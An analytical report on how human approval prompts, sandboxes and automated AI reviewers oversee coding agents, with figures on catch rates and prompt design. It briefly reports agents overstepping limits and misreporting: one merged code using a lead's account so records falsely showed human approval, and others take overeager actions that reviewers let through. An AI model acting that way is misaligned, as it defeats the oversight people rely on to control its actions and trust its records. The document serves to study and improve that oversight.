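In the experiment, 77% of participants disagreed that the checkpoints disrupted their flow, but they had no work other than supervising the agent. *LHAW* (2026) lists three drawbacks of asking a person during a long task: it interrupts the person, leaves the agent idle, and reduces the person's trust if the agent asks too often. It leaves combining these into one decision to future work.

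The time a person needs to return to other work is easy to add to the model, because it makes every check take longer. In the two-step example at 50% accuracy, suppose it adds one unit of time per check.

| Cost of resuming other work, per check | Check only at the end | Check after step 1 as well |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.25 | 8.00 |
| 1 | 11.50 | 11.75 |

The best schedule changes once resuming takes more than half a unit. So someone watching the agent should have the early checkpoint, while someone writing a report should check only at the end.

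For longer tasks, Zhao and colleagues derived a formula for the best number of steps between checks:

k = ½ × (√(c² + 4c/β) − c), where β = −ln(1 − e)

When errors are rare, the best number of steps between checks, k, is close to √(c/e), where c is the work one check takes, measured in agent steps, and e is the chance of an error at each step. A check that takes four times as much work should therefore come about half as often. The formula assumes that the agent redoes everything since the last check if a check finds a mistake. Zhao and colleagues tested it with a program that checked the arithmetic perfectly. When a check took as much work as 1, 4 and 16 steps, the intervals that required the least total work, of those they tried, were 4, 8 and 16 steps respectively, as they had predicted.

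The formula can also give a rough schedule for human checks. If an agent step and a check each take 10 seconds, the table gives the best number of steps between checks.

| Accuracy per step | No other work to resume | 2 s to resume | 60 s to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91% | 2.8 | 3.0 | 5.8 |
| 95.1% | 4.0 | 4.3 | 8.8 |
| 99% | 9.5 | 10.3 | 23.1 |

A resumption lag of about two seconds, similar to those in many laboratory experiments, hardly affects how often the agent should stop for a check. If each check requires the person to read the agent's log, and they then need a minute to find their place in their own work, the best interval between checks roughly doubles. Making it easier to resume work after a check therefore lets the agent check in more often without taking more of the person's time overall.

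These figures treat a second of the agent's time as equal to a second of the person's. That suits someone who is waiting for the agent, as participants in the experiment were. The agent's work made up 78% of their total time. A person with other work loses much less while the agent redoes a step. If they value ten seconds of the agent's time as much as one of their own, the best interval between checks at 95.1% accuracy rises from 4 steps to 10, even if they lose no time resuming their work.

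### Several agents and one person

When several agents share a supervisor, a check for one delays the others. Wang and colleagues modelled a closely related problem, in which each agent lacks a piece of information. In each period, an agent can search existing records for the information or do work that does not need it. It can also ask the person, who is available only some of the time and answers one question per period. The model has separate penalties for interrupting the person, taking up their time with an answer, searching, and delaying each task.

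An agent with other work to do should sometimes ask sooner than one without. In one example, an agent with nothing else to do should search the records first, because waiting for an answer would leave it idle. An agent with one piece of work left should ask at once and, if the person is free to answer, do that work while it waits. If this second agent searched first, the chance that the person has to answer a question would fall from 75% to 50%, but the total cost would rise slightly, from 3.55 units to 3.60. The number of questions an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of how well it uses a person's attention.

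The best order for answering questions depends on all the agents that are waiting. Suppose agent A's task is urgent, but A has a 75% chance of finding its answer in the records. Agent B's task is less urgent, and B has only a 10% chance. With only these two waiting, answering A first gives a slightly lower loss (6.10 units compared with 6.14). If agent C is also waiting and cannot find its answer at all, answering B first gives the lower loss (7.36 compared with 7.65), because A will probably find its own answer and leave the person free for C. A queue that ranks each request by its own urgency would put A and B in the same order both times, so it would get one of these cases wrong.

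In 864 simulated cases, a policy that took these delays into account had an average cost 18% to 31% lower than those of three simple rules for when to ask. The researchers also tested the policy with real language-model agents, but a script replaced the person and always gave the right answer. The results therefore concern the order of requests and don't show whether a tired supervisor would answer them well.

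Agents can also keep working while they wait for a check. *Sherlock* (2025) describes a system that does this with automated checks, placed at the steps where errors do the most damage. Its developers found those steps by deliberately introducing faults. The agent continues while a check runs and goes back if the check fails. If a person did the checking, they could finish the paragraph they were on before looking, without leaving the agent idle. The agent could only continue with steps it can undo, so it could keep editing a draft but would have to wait before sending it.

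## Which prompts can be removed, and what replaces them

An agent has good reason to ask before sending an email, because sending can't be undone, but much less reason to ask before running the same tests for the tenth time. Removing routine prompts saves time and leaves people more attention for the remaining ones, but something else then has to stop the occasional harmful action that no longer triggers a prompt.

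### When asking is worthwhile

Asking before an action is worthwhile if

p × L × c > k

where p is the chance that the action is harmful, L is the loss if it goes ahead, c is the catch rate, and k is the cost of interrupting the person, including the time they need to get back to their own work. The left side is the average loss that a prompt prevents. Horvitz's rule for a single interruption has no separate term for a person who gives the wrong answer, but with approval prompts that term can decide the matter.

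Suppose an action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying 600 minutes of work, and a prompt takes up half a minute of the person's time. If the person catches every harmful action, the prompt saves 0.6 minutes on average, slightly more than it takes up. At the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's paid testers, it saves 0.08 minutes, and at the catch rate of nearly 60% in Yan's experiment, it saves about 0.36. The person would have to catch more than 83% of harmful actions for the prompt to save more time than it takes up.

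Larger losses change the answer. The table keeps the same chance of harm and the same half-minute cost.

| Loss if the action is harmful | Saved per prompt if people catch everything | Saved per prompt if they catch 13.6% | Worth asking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 min | 0.01 min | 0.001 min | No |
| 600 min | 0.6 min | 0.08 min | Only with a very careful reviewer |
| 6,000 min | 6 min | 0.82 min | Yes |
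| 60,000 min | 60 min | 8.2 min | Yes |

At 13.6%, asking saves more time on average than it takes when the possible loss exceeds about 61 hours of work. Even then, most of the expected loss can remain. In the 6,000-minute row, a prompt reduces the average loss per action from 6 minutes to 5.2.

Whether an action can be undone matters as much as the size of the loss. A person can review many reversible edits together at a checkpoint, but irreversible actions need a decision beforehand. The average loss is also a poor guide when a single action, such as publishing patients' records, could ruin a person or company. For those actions, it makes sense to ask for approval even when the average loss seems too small to justify an interruption, and it is better still to make the agent unable to take them.

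The rule is harder to apply because nobody knows p exactly, and it can differ widely between two uses of the same command. The catch rate also falls as prompts accumulate, so each extra prompt makes the others slightly less effective, and k should include that effect.

### What people do when there are too many prompts

Users already remove prompts themselves, often far more broadly than this rule justifies. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had manually written an allow rule for shell commands, and that share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. It also gives figures of 5% for rules that allow any shell command and 43% for rules that allow everything run through a programming language such as Python, but doesn't say whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule.

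A rule that allows all Python commands allows nearly everything, since a Python program can do almost anything its user can. A single approval can be just as broad. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains.

Prompts also catch less because 25% of interactive sessions start with checks bypassed. If harmful actions were spread evenly across sessions, prompts could catch at most 75% of them, even if people answered every prompt correctly. The true limit may be higher, because some people bypass checks only in disposable environments where little can go wrong.

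*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that many approve actions carelessly without changing any settings. Of all those surveyed, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive data in files to 36% for using the internet or connected services. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often did so for at least one type of action.

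Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who gave agents more freedom compensated with closer checks or more safeguards. Knowing about the risks did not seem to help. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no such problem. Heavy users may hear of more problems and also approve more carelessly, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The answers are self-reported and the sample isn't representative, but the results give little reason to expect that warning people about risk will make them read every prompt.

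### Confined environments

A sandbox limits which files an agent's commands can change and which parts of the network they can reach. This reduces L because a mistaken command can damage only what is inside the sandbox. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, enforces these limits on macOS, Linux and Windows. The agent works freely within the limits and asks for approval when it needs to exceed them.

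Confinement can remove most prompts on its own. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative snapshot of Codex at work inside OpenAI, where a second model reviewed the requests to leave the sandbox:

| What happened | Actions out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox | 9,280 |
| Left the sandbox after the reviewer approved | 713 |
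| Reviewer blocked it, and the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Reviewer blocked it, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

With the reviewer, only three actions interrupted someone, compared with 720 that would have without it. These proportions depend on the work and on where the company sets the boundary.

Sandboxes take effort to maintain. Anthropic points out that each new capability needs configuring and that anything requiring access to the network or the wider computer breaks the isolation. OpenAI's setup for its own staff allows expected network destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. A developer then sees a prompt the first time an agent needs an unfamiliar website, instead of at every connection.

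A sandbox also doesn't protect the files inside it. An agent can overwrite a morning's unsaved work in its own folder without exceeding its limits. Saving versions frequently reduces how much is lost.

### Allow rules

A narrow allow rule for "npm test" removes a prompt that a developer might otherwise answer dozens of times a day, and it leaves every other command subject to review. The developer decides once, when they can think it through.

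Such rules are weak because they match a command's text and ignore its circumstances. Sending code to a shared repository is routine if the repository is private and a leak if it is public, but the command may look the same in both cases.

Rules can also add checks. In Claude Code, a deny rule blocks an action in every mode, and an ask rule brings back the prompt even when an automated reviewer handles everything else. Vorwerck reports that engineers at Nuro, a self-driving company, use deny rules to block the most dangerous commands, such as deleting a folder and everything in it.

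### Automated reviewers

An automated reviewer checks actions at almost no cost to the person's attention, so it can look at many more of them. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code handles an action in this order, with some exceptions at each step:

1. It applies the user's allow, ask and deny rules. It sets aside very broad allow rules, such as those covering all of Python, so that the reviewer still sees these commands.
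2. It lets the agent read files, and edit those in its working folder, without review.
3. It sends nearly everything else to the reviewer, mostly shell commands and network requests.
4. If the reviewer blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way. The user sees a notification and can approve the action for another try.
5. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the ordinary approval prompts return. Once the person approves the action in question, the reviewer takes over again.

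Other agents use much the same sequence. OpenClaw's automatic mode, for example, runs actions that match its allow rules, sends the rest to a reviewer, and prompts a person for approval when the reviewer cannot safely approve.

Anthropic built its reviewer in two stages to limit false alarms. A fast filter flags anything suspicious, and a slower stage reasons about what the filter flagged. Anthropic's tests on real actions from its employees' sessions show what the second stage changes:

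| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions let through |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The slower stage cuts false alarms from 850 to 40 per 10,000 harmless actions, but it lets through some harmful actions that the filter had caught. Anthropic could have sent the flagged actions to a person instead. An engineer at Nuro had begun building a similar system that approved about 90% of actions automatically and sent the sensitive ones to a human. To catch more harmful actions than Anthropic's slower stage, the person would have to refuse about 89% of those the filter flagged. Someone who knows the work well might manage that for a few prompts a day, but probably not for hundreds.

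Returning to prompts after repeated blocks is a better use of people's time because they then usually have a real decision to make. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent would take about 5,000 harmless actions before twenty were blocked by mistake, and three mistaken blocks in a row would be very rare if the mistakes were independent. Repeated blocks therefore usually have a specific cause. The agent may be persisting with something risky, or, as Anthropic suggests, the reviewer may lack information about the company's systems.

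Asking a person to approve every action, in addition to using the reviewer, would have stopped only six more of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the tester study. At the 600-minute loss and 1 in 1,000 chance of harm assumed earlier, each extra prompt would save about a fifth of a second on average. It would take more time than it saved until the possible loss reached nearly 1,500 hours.

OpenAI's reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests to leave the sandbox and refused 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. Anthropic's reviewer stopped 83% of overeager actions, but Anthropic used real cases, so the two rates are not directly comparable. Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating their reviewer as a guarantee of security, and Anthropic states that its own "does not guarantee safety".

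### Product defaults in late 2026

Defaults matter because many people never change them. When Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the automated reviewer as an optional preview, Claude Code still asked before every file edit and shell command by default. Anthropic made the reviewer the default on its individual and team plans in August 2026 and later extended this to other plans. OpenAI's Codex still uses a person as the default reviewer, but asks them only about actions that cross the sandbox boundary.

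| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews by default | A second model | The user |
| What runs without review | Reading files and editing those in the working folder | Reading and editing files in the workspace, and routine local commands |
| What the reviewer sees | Most shell commands and network requests | Internet use and anything outside the workspace |
| How to change the reviewer | Switch to Manual mode | Turn on automatic review in the settings |

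The Claude Code column applies to interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor with recent versions of Claude Code. People who had already chosen another default keep it, and administrators can turn the reviewer off. Organisations using Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law start in Manual mode, as do automated runs with no mode set. Nobody is there to answer prompts in those automated runs, so Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval unless someone has arranged for it in advance. In late October, Anthropic announced that the reviewer would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps.

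The Codex column follows OpenAI's permissions guide, *权限*, which recommends approval prompts for most tasks. OpenAI nevertheless encourages people to try automatic review, and in October 2026 it stopped counting these reviews against the usage limits of people signed in with a ChatGPT account. 新浪财经 (2026), a Chinese financial news service, quotes the head of Codex as saying that the default easily leads to decision fatigue unless people spend a lot of time setting up rules.

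### Whether fewer prompts help

Removing prompts lets agents work for longer without stopping. It is harder to establish whether people get more done and whether they are harmed less.

Anthropic reports that team and enterprise customers who use the automated reviewer produce about 25% more pull requests (proposals to merge finished code into a project). But these users or their employers adopted the reviewer while it was optional. Teams that try new features early may already have been more productive, or may have had more work that suited agents. Anthropic does not say whether it compared these users with other users or with their own earlier output.

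The time people spend answering prompts can explain only part of a gain that large. Fifty half-minute prompts would take about 5% of an eight-hour day. Much of the rest could come from agents that work while their users are away. An engineer at Nuro told Vorwerck that one agent ran from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and had three pull requests ready in the morning. More pull requests also mean more code for people to check, so a 25% increase may not mean 25% more useful work. A company could get a better estimate by giving the reviewer to randomly chosen teams first and comparing the code each team still uses months later.

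Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious unintended harm, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. The rate was higher with manual approval at every level of severity that Anthropic tested. These percentages do not give the risk of harm in an average session, which also depends on how often Anthropic's safety systems flag each kind of session.

Suppose the systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of automated ones. Serious unintended harm would then occur in 6.3 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 10,000 automated ones, reversing the ranking. These flagging rates are invented, and Anthropic's real ones may be equal. The reviewer keeps its advantage unless the systems flag its sessions more than 2.6 times as often as manual ones.

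Counting blocked actions also doesn't show how much damage the reviewer prevented unless we know how many of those actions were harmful. At Gusto, a software company, about 10% of sessions included at least one block, which Anthropic presents as a sign that the reviewer is useful. But a reviewer that mistakenly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions would have about a 10% chance of blocking at least one in a session with 26 harmless actions.

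Given this evidence, an automated reviewer is likely safer than bypassing checks, and plausibly safer than prompts people approve by habit. The evidence does not show that the reviewer is safer than a person who carefully reads a few important requests.

### What a person still contributes

Someone has to answer for what an agent does, and they can only do that if the approval is really theirs. A cloud engineer at Gusto, who checks each action by hand when an agent works on live infrastructure, told Vorwerck that "you're still responsible for what happens". *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) cites a study at a financial technology start-up that had begun to require a second person's review before merging code. In 71 of the next 263 merges, the only approval came from an agent using the technical lead's account, so the records wrongly showed human approval.

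A person who approves a prompt without reading it is still accountable for a decision they never really made. It would be more honest to record that an automated reviewer allowed the action and who chose to rely on that reviewer. Few developers keep such records; in a survey by Wu and colleagues, only 20% said they log or audit their agents' actions.

A second model may also make the same mistakes as the first. Claude Code's reviewer is by default another Claude model, and the two might misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way. A person can misread it too, but a weakness in one widely used reviewer affects all of its users at once. Anthropic tries to make the reviewer more independent by hiding the agent's explanations and command results from it. Anthropic found that the reviewer did worse on overeager actions when it could see them.

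Giving the reviewer a separate session from the agent may not make it independent enough. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* cites an experiment in which a reviewer in a fresh session found more planted errors than a second review in the original session, but did not do reliably better than a single review in that session. The testers rarely caught what the reviewer had missed, so people are not fully independent either.

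The best reason to keep a person in the decision is that they have information the reviewer lacks. Anthropic's reviewer cannot see the results of earlier commands, so it cannot determine whether an agent that wants to cancel "job abc123" looked up that ID or made it up. It also has no information about a customer demonstration planned for a test server this afternoon unless someone has mentioned it. Most importantly, only the user knows what they meant to allow, and the reviewer misjudged this in most of its misses.

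Developers' own accounts also suggest that misunderstandings are the main problem. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% said they step in because an agent has misunderstood the task or is heading the wrong way, and 34% because it is about to run a risky command. 65% also said an agent should check in about changes to critical, live or security-sensitive code, and 57% said it should check in about ambiguous instructions.

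This makes it questionable that Claude Code's automatic mode, which removes routine permission prompts, also nudges the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. Neither side usually learns anything new from a permission prompt about a harmless command, but an early question about the goal can prevent an hour of work on the wrong task, as the experiments by Gulati and colleagues suggest.

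Some users of automated reviewers have chosen to keep certain prompts. The Nuro engineer who runs all his coding sessions with the reviewer goes back to manual approval when the agent comments on colleagues' code. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, has set the reviewer not to approve messages to other people. An automated reviewer could correctly classify most of these comments and messages as harmless, but that would not show whether the user would want to send them.

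## How to design the prompts that remain

Once rules, sandboxes and automated reviewers handle routine requests, a developer may see only a few prompts a day, for actions such as emailing a customer or changing a live database. These prompts can take longer to answer if the extra time leads to better decisions.

### Approving a plan before work starts

If an agent shows its plan first, a person can correct a misunderstanding before the agent acts on it. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that browses the web and runs code. The agent asks a question if the request is unclear, then lists its steps in plain language. It starts only when the person has edited or accepted them, and asks again if it later needs a new plan.

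Approving a plan should cause little disruption, because the person has just given the agent the task and has probably not started anything else. This is an inference, as the researchers did not measure resumption lag. They watched 12 people use the prototype for an hour each, on tasks such as ordering a pizza and working out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Seven participants edited plans, usually to add their own preferences.

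Accepting a plan did not protect people from the agent's mistakes in carrying it out. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) gives error counts from what appear to be the same sessions. Ten of 12 completed attempts at the aquarium task ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the six people noticed. People cannot tell from a planned step such as "find the ticket prices" that the agent might guess one.

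Mozannar and colleagues also had a language model play the user on 162 test questions. When the simulated user had a human-written plan for each question, the share of correct answers rose from 30.3% to 51.9%. But the simulated user also helped during the work and gave the final answer in 18% of cases, so the gain from better planning alone is unknown.

Claude Code's plan prompt combines the decision to accept a plan with the decision about how closely to supervise the work. According to Anthropic's documentation, a developer can accept the plan and let the automated reviewer handle what follows, accept it and approve each edit by hand, or send the agent back to planning. Someone who has thought hard about the plan may not have thought about supervision. Pressing Shift+Tab while the prompt is open also approves the plan, which is a poor choice of key because people use it elsewhere in the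 program to switch permission modes.

Plan approval works best for settling the goal and general method. The plan can also state where the agent will stop to ask about actions that can't be undone.

### What the prompt should show

The content of a prompt is one of the few design choices that researchers have tested directly on approvals. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* reports an experiment in which 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests from an agent, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt:

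| Prompt | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests approved | Median time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45% | 92% | 16 s |
| Exact details of the action | 57% | 90% | 23 s |
| Details, the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps | 68% | 88% | 39 s |
| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 76% | 86% | 33 s |

For example, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor, and the agent asks to send the auditor a file called "report.csv". The short description looks harmless. The fourth prompt quotes the user's restriction and explains that the agent built the file from raw invoice rows. It leaves the reviewer to decide whether sending the file would violate the restriction.

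Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last two prompts contained the same facts, and the difference between them could be due to chance. After adjustment, the combined statement reduced approvals of harmful requests by 7.9 percentage points, but the plausible range ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8.

The fourth prompt took 17 seconds longer to answer than the first, and nearly all of the extra time was spent reading. If one request in 200 is harmful and the catch rate rises by as much as it did here, the extra reading saves time overall when a harmful action would take more than about three hours to repair. The gains in practice may be smaller, because these volunteers had no other work to do and half of their requests were harmful.

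A good prompt for an agent that wants to run "git push --force origin release" might therefore contain the following (the details are invented):

| Part of the prompt | Text |
|---|---|
| Effect | Replaces the shared release branch and removes four changes by two colleagues |
| Destination | The company's main code repository |
| Can it be undone? | Only if someone has kept a copy of the four changes |
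| Your request | "Fix the login bug on my branch" |
| Exact command | git push --force origin release |

The line about undoing an action has less evidence than the others. Salerno and colleagues recommended making reversibility clearer based on practitioners' answers, but did not test a prompt that did so. In Microsoft's prototype, developers classify each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible, and a model judges the possibly irreversible ones. Six of the 12 participants still thought approval was unnecessary for adding an item to a shopping cart, while several wanted it for payments.

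A description of an action's effects is only as accurate as the software that produces it. In the auditor example, the software bases its statement on a record of what the agent did and which files it used to make others, without using the agent's own account. In a separate test, this software detected 89.2% of 120 violations. A reviewer who comes to rely on its statements may be less likely to notice the violations it misses. Even when the statements were correct, people struggled with violations that depended on several linked steps. They approved 7 of 30 such requests with the combined statement, the same number as with the log.

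Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that a better display can make people more confident without making them much more accurate. They had 12 people use either an agent's ordinary log or a new display to judge whether the agent had answered questions correctly. The new display added a checklist of the task's requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence.

| | Ordinary log | New display |
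|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements, out of 48 | 35 | 37 |
| Time to identify a wrong answer as wrong | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

One likely reason is that the checklist relied on the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the display showed a green tick. A prompt should therefore mark which claims come from the agent and which the software has checked. It should also avoid suggesting an answer. Yan's prompts, for example, described each action without recommending approval.

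The choice of answers in a prompt also matters. Four participants in the Microsoft study wanted an alternative to accepting or rejecting an action. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting people distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. For example, a developer who refuses to let an agent delete a folder could choose "not this folder" or "don't delete anything to free up space". They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because people may have approved out of fatigue. If software offers an allow rule after ten approvals, a tired user may accept it and give the agent standing permission.

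### Queues and waiting for a breakpoint

A queue holds requests while the agent continues with work that does not depend on them. For example, an agent waiting for permission to install a charting package could write the code that prepares the data. None of the studies of agent interfaces described here compared queued approvals with immediate ones, so the evidence for the expected benefits comes from the timing experiments and from models of agents that share a supervisor.

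A request can become outdated while it waits for approval. For example, an agent may add customers' addresses to a file after asking to send it but before the developer approves. The approval should therefore apply only to the exact action and file version the developer saw, and any later change should bring the prompt back. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* describes software that ties approvals to the reviewed details.

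People also have to notice that something is waiting. Microsoft's prototype puts a red dot next to any task that needs an answer. Most participants who commented on the dot understood it, but two found it confusing. Two participants had trouble telling what a task had done when they came back to it, and two suggested a status summary for each task. A queue entry could include one, such as "data ready, waiting to install the charting package, 6 minutes".

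The queue can then hold its notices until a breakpoint. The maximum wait can be ten or fifteen seconds if the agent has nothing else to do, and longer if it has other work or the action is dangerous enough that the user should review it at a quiet moment. Urgent requests, such as one to disable a leaked access key, should appear at once.

The person or their organisation should define which cases are urgent. If the agent could label any request as urgent, it might do so just to finish its job sooner.

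Resumption lag is harder to interpret in an office than in a laboratory task. *Resumption Lag at Interruptible Timing might not be short in Actual Environment* describes a study in which office workers were expected to resume work sooner when interrupted as they switched between applications, but they took longer. They may have been between jobs and in no hurry to start the next one, in which case the delay did little harm. A team therefore cannot judge a breakpoint detector by resumption lag alone, and should also ask people how disruptive the prompts were.

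### Grouping requests

If eight requests are grouped together, the developer leaves and returns to their own work once instead of eight times. Two participants in the Microsoft study said they preferred to get several clarifying questions in one interruption. Questions are safer to group than approvals, because a person has to think of an answer to each question but can approve a whole list with one click.

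A person who spot-checks a list can easily miss the one bad action in it. If they look closely at three of eight requests chosen at random, there is a 62.5% chance that they never examine the harmful one. In practice, people don't choose at random. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people often checked the parts that were easy to verify, such as arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. One participant, faced with a long list of requirements, predicted they would check only some. This evidence comes from reviews of finished answers, but people probably check lists of approvals the same way.

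Grouping can also reveal harm that spans several actions, such as exporting a customer list and then emailing a file to a supplier. The steps of one operation should therefore appear in the same view, even if each needs its own answer.

For routine requests, the safest groups contain actions of the same kind with the same destination, so that an unusual one stands out. Four package installations can share a prompt if all four packages are well known. If one was published yesterday, it should get its own prompt, as should any action that can't be undone or that sends data outside the company. The developer should also be able to refuse one item without refusing the rest. Otherwise, the easiest way to get three useful packages is to accept a fourth that the developer would have refused.

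The effect of grouping requests on the catch rate is uncertain. People might pay more attention if they see fewer prompts, or less if each prompt gives them more to read. An experiment could settle this by showing the same requests, including the same harmful actions, one at a time to some people and grouped to others.

### Helping people find their place

An interface can make work easier to resume by preserving the cues that Hodgetts and Jones found people rely on. An editor could keep the same lines on the screen, leave the cursor where it was, and briefly highlight the last edit. These cues do not change the prompt itself, so they should have little direct effect on the catch rate.

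Interruptions bear more directly on safety when one person supervises several agents. If a second prompt pulls a reviewer away from the first, the interface should keep the first one open, with Yes unselected and a mark at the last item they checked. This would reduce the chance that they approve a list they have only half read, but it hasn't been tested.

Prompts should help people resume their work at the right place, which can take slightly longer. In *Recovering from an interruption*, Brumby, Cox and colleagues (2013) interrupted people with mental arithmetic while they entered data in a fixed sequence. When errors led to longer delays, people resumed more slowly and made fewer errors. In a second experiment, the software prevented people from resuming for ten seconds after the interruption, which also reduced errors.

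A ten-second lock after most approval prompts would take too much time for the errors it prevents. In the laboratory, interruptions of 4.4 seconds caused about one additional sequence error for every 25 interruptions. Even if a lock prevented all of these errors, people would wait 250 seconds for each error prevented. That would be worthwhile for a nurse programming a drug pump, but not for a developer who can undo a mistake in a minute. A visible list of completed steps is a less time-consuming precaution and lets the person resume as soon as they are ready.

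### Making serious approvals slower

Some prompts should be hard to approve without reading. In *Your Attention Please* (2013), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues tested ways of forcing attention to the most important field in a security dialog. In their first experiment, 2,277 people evaluating online games saw what looked like a Windows request to install software, with the publisher listed as either "Microsoft" or "Miicr0s0ft". A later experiment, with 872 people, measured whether the designs still worked after many repetitions. Participants dismissed the same dialog repeatedly until the text in the field they had learned to ignore changed to an instruction to press No.

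| Design | Installed from "Miicr0s0ft" | Installed from Microsoft | Noticed the changed field at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dialog | 61% | 63% | 13% |
| Field in yellow on black | 39% | 65% | 19% |
| Moving highlight and a locked button | 31% | 60% | 59% |
| Retyping the field | 32% | 60% | 73% |

With the ordinary dialog, people installed software from the fake publisher almost as often as from the real one. Bright colours helped when the dialog was new but hardly at all after about 22 repetitions. The designs that made people wait or act before approving kept much of their effect. They added effort only to the risky choice, so people could always cancel immediately.

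The repetition experiment involved no security decision, and people who found the dialogs annoying had an extra reason to look for a way to escape them. It also lasted only five minutes, so the designs could lose their effect over weeks of use.

People sometimes accept a danger even after a prompt draws their attention to it. Of the 31 people who retyped the fake publisher's name and installed the software, 23 later picked that name from a list, so they had evidently read it and gone ahead. In pilot tests, people who had noticed the errors in the name often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software. An approval prompt therefore has to make people look at a detail and explain why it matters.

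Too much friction can also deter people from harmless actions. In another of the experiments, a game asked for access either to a website cookie or to every file on the computer. Requiring people to retype the permission cut approvals of the dangerous request from 51% to 7%, and of the harmless one from 57% to 23%. Only about 30 people saw each retyping version, so the figures are uncertain. A ten-second wait also lowered approvals of both requests, which suggests that people were partly avoiding the effort.

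A short delay before users can confirm may give much of the benefit of a longer one. Gould, Cox and colleagues (2016), in *Now Check Your Input*, had 32 students copy six-digit numbers and secretly swapped two digits in some of them before the students confirmed. Students corrected 34% of these errors when they could confirm at once, 62% when the software locked the button for three seconds, and 65% when it locked it for six.

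The effect was much weaker among 195 people who did the task online with locks of up to ten seconds. Nearly half of them (91) switched to another window at least once while the button was locked. The researchers' model predicts about two such switches over 80 entries with a three-second lock, and about ten with a nine-second one. Developers would probably be even more likely to switch, because the work the prompt interrupted is in another window. A long lock could therefore cause a second interruption without getting them to read the prompt.

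For an agent's rare, serious actions, these results favour a lock of about three seconds, or making the user retype the detail that would reveal a mistake. For example, a developer might have to type the database's name, "customers-live", before the agent can delete it. Typing "yes" or "confirm" would take effort without making the developer read the name. None of these experiments involved an agent, so the size of the benefit is a guess. People also tolerate friction less the more often they encounter it, and a developer who often has to retype names may well turn the prompts off.

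### An illustration: 40 prompts in one afternoon

The following example is an illustration, with invented requests and times. A developer spends the afternoon writing a design document while an agent adds a new payment method to an online shop. The agent raises 40 prompts, and the developer spends an average of 12 seconds on each. The redesign treats them as follows:

| Request | Prompts before | Change | Prompts after | Developer's time after |
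|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the plan | 0 | Added before work starts | 1 | 90 s |
| Run the project's tests | 14 | Removed by a narrow allow rule | 0 | 0 s |
| Edit files in the project folder | 9 | Removed, with one checkpoint at the end | 0 | 180 s |
| Read documentation websites | 5 | Removed by allowing three named sites | 0 | 0 s |
| Install packages | 4 | Grouped and queued | 1 | 35 s |
| Restart the shared test server | 3 | Grouped and queued | 1 | 25 s |
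| Message colleagues | 2 | Delayed, but kept separate | 2 | 50 s |
| Upload a test log to an outside service | 1 | Delayed and rewritten | 1 | 35 s |
| Change the live database | 1 | Delayed and made slower | 1 | 60 s |
| Disable a leaked access key | 1 | Shown at once | 1 | 15 s |
| **Total** | **40** | | **8** | **490 s** |

Removing the first three groups of prompts depends on having a sandbox. An agent that can edit the tests and run them without asking can run any code, so two permissions that look harmless combine into a very broad one.

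While the packages wait in the queue to be installed, the agent writes code that doesn't need them. When the developer finishes a section of the document, they see two prompts, one for the four packages and one for the server restarts. Approving the second allows up to three restarts before five o'clock, and the prompt lists the colleagues who are using the server.

The two messages and the upload wait for the next break. The messages have separate prompts because the developer may want to send one and not the other. The original upload prompt showed only a command and a file name. The new one shows that the log contains customers' email addresses, which the agent copied into the test data two hours earlier, and that the outside service keeps its logs for 90 days.

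The database change comes last, after the developer has finished writing and reviewed the code at the checkpoint. The prompt shows how many rows will change and whether a backup exists. The Yes button stays locked until the developer types the database's name, while No works immediately. Only the request to disable the leaked key interrupts the developer mid-sentence, because the key can be misused until it is disabled.

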